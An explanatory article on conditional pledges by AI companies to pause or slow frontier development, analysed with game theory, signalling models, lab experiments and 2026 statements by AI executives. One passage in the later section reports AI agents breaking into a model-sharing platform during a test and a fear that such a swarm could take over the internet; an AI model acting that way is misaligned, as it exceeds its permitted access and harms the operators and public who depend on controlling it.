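# Insincere conditional pledges: promises of restraint whose conditions the signers expect never to be met

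## What is an insincere conditional pledge?

A conditional pledge is a public promise to act, or to hold back, if a stated event happens. Governments make such pledges in climate and arms talks, and during 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies have spoken in similar terms about slowing their work. A conditional pledge is insincere when the signer makes it for the credit it brings, expects the event never to happen, and would not want to keep the promise if the event happened.

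At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he said. Advocates of AI safety applauded. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces a newsletter in which the writer Robert Wright called this "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects the other companies to agree soon.

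Taken literally, Hassabis's answer committed him only to advocacy, because Chang asked whether he would argue for a pause, not whether Google DeepMind would stop training models. He gave no date or length for the pause, and did not say which models it would cover or who would check. The condition is also unclear. Chang's question, as Wright quotes it, covers companies, while the version in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* covers every company and every country. A deal among a handful of firms is very different from one that binds the US and Chinese governments. Hassabis took the wider reading. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

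None of this makes the answer dishonest. He was answering a hypothetical question on stage, and someone who badly wanted a worldwide pause could have used the same words.

The condition of a pledge is the event that must happen before the signer has to do anything, and performance is what the signer must then do. If the condition never comes true, the signer has kept the promise whatever they do in the meantime, just as someone who promises to lend an umbrella if it rains has kept their word through a dry month. Never having broken the pledge is therefore very weak evidence that a signer is sincere. A sincere signer would perform if the condition came true, and would be glad to see it come true.

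Some imaginary developers show how the cases differ:

- A sincere pledge with a likely condition. Two developers have nearly finished negotiating a three-month delay to their next models, and one of them announces that it will delay if the other does. It expects to have to keep its word within weeks.
- A sincere pledge with an unlikely condition. A developer says it will stop training larger models if all its American and Chinese competitors stop too. Its leaders put the chance at one in fifty and spend money and political favours trying to raise it.
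- A pledge the signer hopes will never fall due. Another developer publishes the same sentence and makes the same estimate, but its leaders find the estimate a relief. They have budgeted for the next three training runs and would start looking for a way out if Beijing said yes.
- A pledge so vague that nobody could say whether its condition had come true. "We will slow down once the industry is ready to act together." Who is the industry, and what would count as ready?

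A conditional pledge is insincere in the strict sense only if the developer making it hopes the condition will never be met. A developer lobbying for a worldwide stop can make the same pledge and think the condition equally unlikely, so proving that a signer thought the condition unlikely does not prove insincerity. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for slowing AI development and, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, has also called the higher forms of global agreement unlikely. These two positions are compatible. Vagueness is also weak evidence of insincerity, because sincere people are often vague, particularly when a journalist surprises them. But if the pledge is vague and the rivals do agree, an insincere signer can still dispute that this was the agreement it had in mind.

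### Why make restraint conditional?

Promises of restraint are often conditional because a party that holds back alone gives up a lot and achieves less than if others joined it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of the companies that train the most capable models wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Huamani and Chan (2026) observed for the Associated Press, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, that the leading labs could in theory slow down whenever they liked. The proposals from industry, however, depend on everyone moving together.

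*Who Can Say No?* bluntly argues for waiting, on the grounds that a company that pauses alone may lose years of progress and drop out of the leading group, and that nobody ends up safer. The claim that nobody ends up safer is probably too strong. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one lab adopts the slower pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow down part of the way. This reduces the industry's risk, though by less than if the rule bound every lab, which is a good reason to prefer a joint rule but a weaker reason to do nothing until one exists.

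### The same promise in two games

Whether "I'll stop if they stop" is honest depends on what the speaker would want to do once the others had stopped. Two standard models in game theory give opposite answers.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each prefers to stop if the other stops. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* retells the story behind the name "stag hunt". Two hunters can catch a deer only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers half a deer to a whole hare, but a hunter who goes for the deer gets nothing if the other wanders off.

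The table gives developer A's payoffs in a race with developer B, whose payoffs mirror A's. Only the order within each column matters. The prisoner's dilemma figures come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which presents the pro-racing view this way to argue against it. The assurance game figures come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025). Both works are mainly about states, but the rankings can also apply to companies.

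| What happens | A's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff, assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 10 |
| A races, B stops | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| A stops, B races | 0 | 0 |

Suppose A has said "I'll stop if they stop", and B stops. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 3 by keeping its word and 4 by breaking it, so it races. In the assurance game, A gets 10 by stopping and 2 by racing, so it stops without being forced to. If B races instead, A races too in both games. The pledge therefore accurately describes what A would do in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it was false from the start.

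A developer in a prisoner's dilemma can still sincerely want a deal, because it prefers both stopping (3) to both racing (2), but the deal must penalize breaking it. Suppose breaking the promise lowers A's payoff by *p*, through fines, lost contracts or damaged reputation. Racing against a rival that has stopped is then worth 4 − *p*, so A keeps its word if *p* is greater than 1. Katzke and Futerman consider a public statement a relatively weak deterrent, since the signer risks only lost credibility and some social disapproval. A developer in an assurance game needs only enough evidence that B has really stopped.

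Journalists tend to describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explained the term by saying that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but that whoever slows alone risks defeat. Transformer used it in much the same way about the executives at Davos. Both statements are true in both columns of the table. The games differ in whether a lab would keep racing after its rivals had stopped. Chang's question to Hassabis came closer to addressing this difference than most of the coverage did.

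In an assurance game, a player doesn't need to be certain that the rival will stop. If A thinks B will stop with probability *q*, stopping is worth 10*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A should stop whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman point out that, in general, the further apart the good and bad outcomes are, the less confidence a player needs. Their numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation changes with a dozen rivals instead of one. Still, it's fair to ask why a signer who warns of catastrophe also insists on near-certainty about every competitor, since that means acting as if the outcomes were much closer in value than they are in this example.

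An honest promise may also be hard to believe. In the assurance game, A gains if B stops even when A itself intends to race, because A then gets 2 instead of 1. So A has a motive to say "I'll stop if you stop" whatever it plans to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that agreements are fragile in such games. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested his argument by letting people talk before they played simple two-player coordination games. Talking moved play towards the outcome that was better for both players, but its effect depended on the payoffs, and the results supported Aumann.

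In recent models, which game the AI developers are in depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed of development, from a full pause to a flat-out race, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the better of the two firms' AI models gets ahead of safety research, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only stable pattern when that risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and mutual restraint is. In between, both patterns are stable, so a firm's best course depends on what it expects its rival to do. That middle range is where a conditional promise is both honest and useful. The model assumes that firms care only about profit, and firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would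 find restraint easier to sustain.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account for two states and offers the clearest test of a pledge. It measures how bad each state thinks it would be to lose control of a superintelligent system, relative to the value of winning the race safely. Above a "cooperation threshold", a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above a separate, higher threshold, it prefers to pause even if the rival races. A state below its cooperation threshold that says "we'll stop if they stop" is making a hollow promise, because it would rather race even if its rival paused. A state between the two thresholds can say it truthfully, and needs the condition because it would pause only if its rival did. A state above both thresholds would pause anyway, so it doesn't need the condition.

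The thresholds can also differ between the leader and the laggard. In what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses even though its rival is racing, and the laggard uses the chance to overtake. The leader would have stopped without any pledge, and the same pledge from the laggard would be worthless. The model is simple and fixes the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but Roussel and colleagues still conclude that the room for a mutual halt currently looks limited.

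### Conditions about rivals and conditions about danger

AI companies also make promises that are conditional on danger, such as a promise to pause if a model passes a certain threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these "if-then commitments", meaning protocols that trigger specific responses when a model reaches a capability level the company set in advance. Most large developers have published some.

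Such a promise can bind a company that acts alone. Its condition also tends to become more likely to be met as models improve, whereas better models don't make competitors more willing to stop. A company that wants to avoid keeping the promise has to exploit the test or the wording, and the wording is often loose enough to allow this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a clear policy of halting development when their safeguards fell short. The best four got 50 percent, and the other eight got 25 percent or less. OpenAI committed to halting further development at a critical level of capability. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the decision with xAI even after the danger appears.

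A condition about danger can also depend on rivals. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. The condition isn't met if tools already available, including a rival's, can do the same damage, however dangerous Meta's own model may be. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a proposal in which developers would share an outside auditor, and each would pause certain work if its own model or another developer's failed a set of safety tests. A rival's model could then require a developer to pause, rather than excuse it from pausing as under Meta's policy. By July 2026, Semafor reported, Hassabis had called for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and for a slowdown coordinated between the leading labs if the body found major risks. Danger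 would trigger the slowdown, but each lab's participation would still depend on the others.

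## Why can a pledge with an unlikely condition cost almost nothing?

A company that promises to stop if its rivals stop gets credit for the promise immediately, but has to stop only if they do. If its leaders are nearly sure the rivals won't, they can expect to give up almost nothing by making the promise. A small model shows how little they can expect to give up, and what would have to change before an insincere signer decided the promise wasn't worth making.

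The model has four quantities, all in the same units except *p*, which is a probability:

- *R* is the goodwill a signer gains by pledging instead of staying silent, such as friendlier regulators or easier recruiting.
- *p* is the signer's own estimate of the chance that the condition will come true.
- *C* is the cost of performing. For an AI company this is mostly lost revenue and a lost lead.
- *K* is the cost of breaking the pledge once it has fallen due, through fines, resignations or plain embarrassment.

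If the condition comes true, an insincere signer can perform and pay *C*, or break its word and pay *K*. It picks the cheaper. When it makes the pledge, it expects to face that bill only with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* times the smaller of *C* and *K*. It pledges whenever

*p* × min(*C*, *K*) < *R*.

Let *R* = 1, *C* = 100 and *K* = 20. If the condition were met, this signer would break its word, because *K* is less than *C*. If it puts *p* at 0.01, the pledge has an expected cost of 0.2 and earns goodwill worth 1, so it pledges. If it puts *p* at 0.1, the expected cost is 2, so it does not pledge. The expected cost equals the value of the goodwill at *p* = 0.05.

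A sincere signer also loses 100 by keeping the pledge, but it values a joint stop at, say, 150. It gains 50 overall if the condition is met, so it pledges at either probability.

### What can the audience infer?

Suppose the public thinks that 30 percent of developers are sincere, and then hears one of them pledge. Let *a* be the share of sincere developers who pledge and *b* the share of insincere developers who do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this developer is sincere is now

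0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*).

At *p* = 0.01 every developer pledges, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the probability that a pledging developer is sincere is 0.3, the same as the public's initial estimate. At *p* = 0.1 the insincere developers don't pledge, so *b* is 0 and the probability is 1. If developers disagree about *p*, and half of the insincere ones think it is low enough to pledge, the probability is about 0.46. The pledge could have the same wording in all three cases.

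The relevant *p* is the signer's own estimate of the probability, not the public's. A signer who knows that talks with a rival have collapsed can make a promise that looks like a large sacrifice to everyone who still thinks the talks are going well. The ideal condition for an insincere signer is one that the audience thinks is quite likely to be met but the signer thinks is hopeless.

Pledging can still benefit a developer when every other developer does it too. A careful audience wouldn't think better of those who pledged, but *R* is the gap between pledging and staying silent, and silence can lose a developer goodwill. If all the sincere developers pledge, the public will assume that a developer that refuses to pledge is insincere. Suppose a developer's goodwill equals the public's confidence in its sincerity, so that one that pledges gets 0.3 and one that refuses gets 0. The gap of 0.3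 is still more than the expected cost of 0.2, so insincere developers keep pledging, even though the public has learned nothing.

### A remote condition and a weak penalty

A pledge can cost almost nothing because *p* is low or because *K* is low, and raising one doesn't raise the other. The table gives an insincere signer's expected cost when *C* is 100. If *R* = 1, the signer pledges whenever that cost is below 1.

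| Chance of the condition coming true | *K* = 0.5 | *K* = 20 | *K* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 1 |
| *p* = 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 10 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 50 |

With *K* at 0.5, the signer would pledge even if the condition were certain to come true, because breaking the pledge would lose it only half of what it had gained. Negotiators have long known about this problem. A Nobel Prize background paper (2018) on Aumann and his fellow game theorist Thomas Schelling notes that a politician may gain from a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, but that commitments that are easy to reverse won't win large concessions.

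In the top row, raising the penalty from 20 to 200 only brings the expected cost up to 1, where the signer breaks even, and raising it to 2,000 would add nothing. Once *K* is larger than *C*, the signer would rather perform than pay the penalty, so its expected cost can never be more than *p* × *C*. At *p* = 0.001 that ceiling is 0.1, so no penalty would deter an insincere signer when the condition is that unlikely.

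A heavy penalty is still useful because it changes what happens if the condition is met. A signer facing a penalty of 200 would stop, even if reluctantly. So a pledge can be reliable without being evidence of good motives. A rival deciding whether to stop should care mostly about reliability, while a voter or prospective employee deciding whom to admire has more reason to care about motives.

Signers usually choose the condition themselves, and the easiest way to make *p* small is to require everyone to join. If a developer has five rivals, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing to stop, the chance that all five agree is one in 32, or about 3 percent. With ten rivals it's about 0.1 percent. In the example above, an insincere signer pledges if *p* is below 5 percent, so it would make a pledge conditional on five such rivals but not on four, where *p* is about 6 percent.

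Real rivals don't decide independently, so the 3 percent is an illustration, not a forecast. One company's agreement makes the next one's more likely, and a serious accident or a treaty between Washington and Beijing could lead all of them to stop at once. If the rivals always made the same choice, *p* would be 50 percent whether there were five or ten. But because the condition requires every rival to agree, *p* can't be higher than the chance that the least willing one does. If a signer thinks there's a 1 percent chance that one particular rival will ever stop, that signer's estimate of *p* can't exceed 1 percent, however willing the others are.

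### When are words alone informative?

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that requires no sacrifice, binds nobody and can't be checked. A pledge with an unlikely condition and a weak penalty comes close to cheap talk. It can still be informative, because people often tell the truth without any incentive to do so.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when unverified claims can be believed, using the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability when her employer doesn't. If an able Sally would be bored by the easy job, and a less able Sally would be miserable in the hard one, the employer can simply ask her. If the hard job pays better and she'd want it regardless of her ability, she'll claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing. In between, if Sally wants to exaggerate only a little, a rough statement from her can be believable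 when a precise one wouldn't be.

A developer usually wants regulators and the public to think it is responsible, whatever it plans to do. When it talks to them, it is in the same position as Sally when she wants the better-paid job.

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for statements about what a speaker will do. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it's true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once listeners believe it. Someone who wants company at dinner and names a restaurant passes both tests, while someone who promises to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both.

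A promise to stop in an assurance game passes only the second test, since a developer that intends to race also gains if its rival believes the promise and stops. Aumann raised this objection and concluded that an agreement to cooperate in such a game conveys no information. Farrell and Rabin thought the objection had merit but suspected that talking would still help a good deal.

Laboratory evidence mostly supports their suspicion, with an important exception. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), one player in each pair sent a written message about their intended move, and then both players chose. In three stag hunts of Aumann's type, pairs reached the better outcome 86 percent of the time, compared with 13 to 21 percent when nobody could send messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 percent of the messages promised cooperation, but only about one sender in ten kept the promise. Charness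 also ran a stag hunt in which senders had to choose their move before writing the message, and the results were not dramatically different from those without messages. A developer that has already paid for its next training runs when it makes its pledge looks more like the senders who chose first.

Another reason for caution about the 86 percent is that Charness's players were in pairs, so a receiver who believed the message could act on it at once. If a pledge depends on ten companies and two governments, one rival's belief in it doesn't meet the condition, and the signer has little reason to prepare to keep it.

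### Costs paid now and costs that may never fall due

Costs might distinguish sincere signers from insincere ones if words don't. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways leaders can make a commitment believable. They can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which takes money whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, typically because voters at home would punish them. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send it and then fail to respond to a challenge.

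A conditional pledge ties its signer's hands, and *K* measures how tightly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes Fearon's definition of a tying-hands signal, which "otherwise entails no costs if no challenge materializes". A government that promises to defend an ally may face an invasion next month, but a company that promises to stop when the whole industry stops can reasonably expect years without a challenge, so Fearon's result on bluffing offers little reassurance about such a company. The result also depends on keeping sunk costs separate from tied hands. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) models mobilization as doing both at once and finds that bluffing then becomes possible.

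Small costs don't help much either. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs and tied hands made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one. That seems sensible, since a cost well below *R* wouldn't deter an insincere signer. Low costs did improve credibility when they were what Quek calls reducible costs, which a signer pays at the start and can recover by following through.

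Leaders can also make loose commitments in good faith. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments avoid binding promises, and did so even during the Cold War, because such promises might draw them into the wrong war. If Reiter is right, sincere leaders also prefer a low *K*.

### Trying to make the condition come true

The model has so far assumed that the signer can only estimate *p*, but a large developer can also change it by lobbying governments, negotiating with rivals, or paying for research into how outsiders could verify a pause. How a signer tries to change *p* reveals more about its sincerity than the pledge does, because sincere signers want *p* to rise and insincere signers want it to fall.

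Suppose an effort that costs 0.5 raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.03. The sincere signer gains 50 if the condition comes true, so the increase is worth 0.02 × 50 = 1 to it, twice what the effort costs. The insincere signer would spend the same 0.5 and also raise its own expected cost by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, for a total loss of 0.9. It would give up as much as 0.2 to make sure the condition never came true.

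In this example, an insincere signer will make the pledge if it earns more than 0.2 in goodwill, but will make the effort only if that earns a further 0.9. A company that badly needs a better reputation might still find the effort worthwhile. It could also choose an effort that impresses the public without changing *p*, such as a conference on international cooperation that no rival attends.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to AI developers. Because nobody can observe developers' intentions, Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake, and borrows examples from biology. Some gazelles jump high when they see a predator, which shows that they'd be hard to catch because a weak gazelle can't jump that high. Poisonous frogs advertise themselves with bright colours, but harmless frogs copy them. A pledge with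 an unlikely condition is as easy to copy as the colours. An agreement to let a rival's inspectors into a data centre is much harder to copy, because it makes a deal more likely and exposes any cheating by the signer.

A lack of effort is harder to interpret. A small developer that can't change *p* has no reason to spend 0.5 on trying, however much it wants a pause. It is fairer to infer insincerity when a company has ready access to heads of government, and the inference is stronger still if that company lobbies against the agreement its pledge depends on.

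### Everyone pledges and nobody moves

Suppose five developers each sincerely pledge to stop training models once the other four have stopped. Each sees that the others are still training, so it carries on without breaking its pledge. The pledges would also allow all five to stop tomorrow, but they give no developer a reason to go first. In the assurance game, a developer that stops alone gets the worst payoff until the others follow.

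The deadlock tends to get worse with time. After a year in which nobody has moved, each developer has reason to lower its estimate of *p*. It then expects to give up even less by repeating the pledge, and has less reason to spend money on bringing the condition about. The deadlock also protects insincere developers, because no pledge ever takes effect and an outsider can't tell how many of the five are sincere.

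Going first is risky because the others' promises are weak evidence that they will follow. Farrell and Rabin describe a firm that tells a competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the firms expect to compete for years, and each would respond to cheating by returning to full production, keeping the bargain can be best for both. But a firm that planned to cheat would make the same offer, because it would profit while its rival held back. Farrell and Rabin still don't dismiss the offer as harmless talk, noting that antitrust law discourages such conversations and that experimental evidence generally supports the law.

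Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used real money to test how many people would do their part if others did. They put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student could keep a token or put it into a common project, which paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Each token contributed produced 1.6 tokens for the group but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. If everyone contributed everything, each student ended up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

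Each student made one ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would give. Then they filled in a table stating how much they'd give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In every group a random draw picked one student whose table would count, and the other three had to give their ordinary contributions. The table was in effect a set of 21 conditional pledges, and the experimenters would enforce any that applied.

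Of the 44 students, 22 gave more as the others gave more. Thirteen wrote zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to about half of the tokens and then gave less and less, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. So many people who say "I will if you will" mean it, but most of them fell a little short of matching the others. Only four students matched the others exactly, and 12 percent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues infer that cooperation among such people would keep falling if they played repeatedly. When the conditional cooperators had to choose without knowing what the others would do, they gave 8.4 tokens out of 20 on average.

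These results suggest that most groups would fail a condition requiring everyone to contribute, even if most of their members weren't free riders. If 13 people in 44 never contribute, the chance that a random group of five contains none of them is about 17 percent, and for a group of ten it's 3 percent. Swiss undergraduates playing once for about $21 are a poor guide to the proportions among AI companies, whose leaders answer to investors and know each other's records. But the same arithmetic would apply to any industry with a few members who won't stop on any terms.

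### Do pledges raise contributions?

Unlike the students in Zurich, who couldn't go back on their tables, governments and companies can usually go back on their pledges. The usual remedy is publicity. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, countries set their own targets and then review one another's progress, a system known as pledge and review. In slides for a symposium that autumn, Barrett (2015) described the review as cheap talk, which in theory shouldn't affect behaviour, and then turned to an experiment to find out whether it would.

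Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, recruited 195 students in Magdeburg and put them in groups of five. Each player had five cheap chips, worth €0.10 each, and 15 expensive ones, worth €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily and reached zero at 100. The players all did best if everyone contributed all their chips, but each did better individually by keeping their own.

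The players chose a group target, announced nonbinding individual pledges, and then contributed in two rounds. Some groups had no review. In the others, the players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) after the pledges, between the two rounds, or at the end. The grades didn't affect anyone's earnings.

In every version, the average pledge was below the target and the average contribution was below the pledge. Review raised pledges in all three versions and targets in two, but its effect on contributions was weaker. The largest increase in contributions, 19 percent, came when players knew that the grading would follow their final contributions, and it was not statistically significant by the usual standards (*P* = .112). An increase of that size would still be worth having, because it accompanied a fall in the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. Players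 who pledged little nearly always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. One or two free riders in a group almost guaranteed a bad result, partly because the others cut their contributions once they noticed.

Results vary with the rules of the game. In *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found that pledge and review failed to improve cooperation in their laboratory test, though some other designs have produced gains. All of these pledges were also easier to judge than a conditional one, because Barrett and Dannenberg's players promised chips outright and their partners soon saw whether they delivered.

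When the players had only the pledges to go on, each extra chip that someone pledged improved their grade by about a third of a point. When they graded after the first round of contributions, pledges made no detectable difference. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades. If a pledge's condition is never met, the audience has only the pledge to judge.

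## What have AI leaders and companies promised to do if their rivals stop?

Most AI leaders who talk about a joint stop have promised to support one, but not to carry it out. A chief executive who says "I would support a pause" can keep that promise by giving a speech, without the halt in training that "we will stop training on the day they do" would require.

One of the oldest and firmest promises by a frontier developer is in OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival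 succeeding within two years.

This promise depends on one rival's success rather than on rivals' restraint, so a single unwilling company can't make the condition unlikely to be met, and the probability tends to rise as the industry advances. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned and safety-conscious. In late 2026, a critic could argue that the promise now applies. Anthropic is a close competitor, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has praised its safety proposals, and anyone who gives it better than even odds of reaching AGI by the end of 2028 should consider the typical trigger met. OpenAI could reply that it expects to get there first, or that Anthropic's values differ from its own, and the Charter gives no outsider the power to overrule that reply.

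In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Sundar Pichai, Google's head, told the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* that the concerns deserved a hearing. When a host suggested that he could simply tell his engineers to stop, he asked what that would mean if others didn't, and said he saw no effective way to do it without governments. He made no promise about what Google would do if governments made a pause workable.

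In September 2025 the campaigner Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to get such a promise. His one demand was that Demis Hassabis say publicly that the company would stop its frontier work if the other major developers did the same. If Hassabis thought they never would, he would have given up very little by making the promise. Four months later at Davos, Hassabis came close with his "I think so", but he agreed only to advocate a pause, not to stop the company's work.

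On a panel with Hassabis that same week, Dario Amodei of Anthropic set a different condition. He said he would like more time too, but that an enforceable agreement with geopolitical rivals was very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the remaining race would be between people like himself and Hassabis, who could work something out. His condition required China to fall far enough behind that its agreement no longer mattered.

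### From June to December 2026

On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company said a real pause would require major AI companies in several countries, "most notably the US and China", to agree to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to a summary in CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Despite the headline, the passage lists requirements for a pause but doesn't call for one to begin, or specify what Anthropic would do if those requirements were met.

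Stopping at the same time spares every company the risk of going first, but the condition would still be unmet if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed and the Chinese developers refused.

The July staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked even less of the companies. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out. The government had to act first, and the letter didn't specify what the labs would do with the tools.

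It's also unclear whom the signatures commit. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". An employee's signature is evidence of what that employee thinks, but even if every other developer stopped, nobody could hold Meta to a letter that its chief executive hadn't endorsed.

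Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the signatories who run these companies, "They could just stop." The letter cited competitive pressure as the reason they don't.

Amodei's essay of 12 September was more specific about who should do what. In it Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. His plan has three steps, each needing more parties than the one before:

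1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone and at once, and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

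The steps can happen out of order, and none of them includes stopping. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. So when the conditions of the second and third steps are met, Anthropic has to slow down, but someone still has to negotiate by how much.

A pledge to slow down can reveal more about a signer's sincerity than a pledge to halt. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" and, as Huamani and Chan reported, that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategically. If so, rivals have less reason to refuse, and the pledge is harder to make insincerely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose again that an insincere signer gains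 goodwill worth 1 and would lose 20 by breaking its word. Keeping a pledge to halt would set it back 100, so it would break the pledge if it fell due. With a 1 percent chance of that happening, its expected loss is only 0.2, and it signs. Keeping a pledge to slow down would set it back only 5, but with a 30 percent chance of the pledge falling due, its expected loss is 1.5, and it stays silent.

Amodei also ranked, by feasibility, the agreements that world leaders might reach. He considered a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still, and he compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. A government could accept the ban on dangerous uses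 without slowing development, so the condition "if China agrees" is unclear unless it specifies the agreement.

Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed with Amodei's assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Agreeing didn't commit either of them to anything, but Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would take them too. He added that the company needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, which removed one possible condition on that work. Altman had been more tentative over the summer, when he told a podcast that "we may have to pace" AI development so that society had time to adapt.

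On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. He also wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added in brackets that if Anthropic ever stopped believing the last of these, "we would stop".

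That bracket contains no condition about rivals. Read literally, it means Anthropic would stop even if OpenAI, Google and every Chinese developer carried on. But the trigger is that Anthropic's own leaders believe safe AI is impossible, a far more pessimistic conclusion than finding that a particular model isn't safe yet.

Amodei also wants the US government to have the power to halt frontier development temporarily for safety reasons, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. A law granting that power would bind Anthropic and its American competitors alike, without waiting for China.

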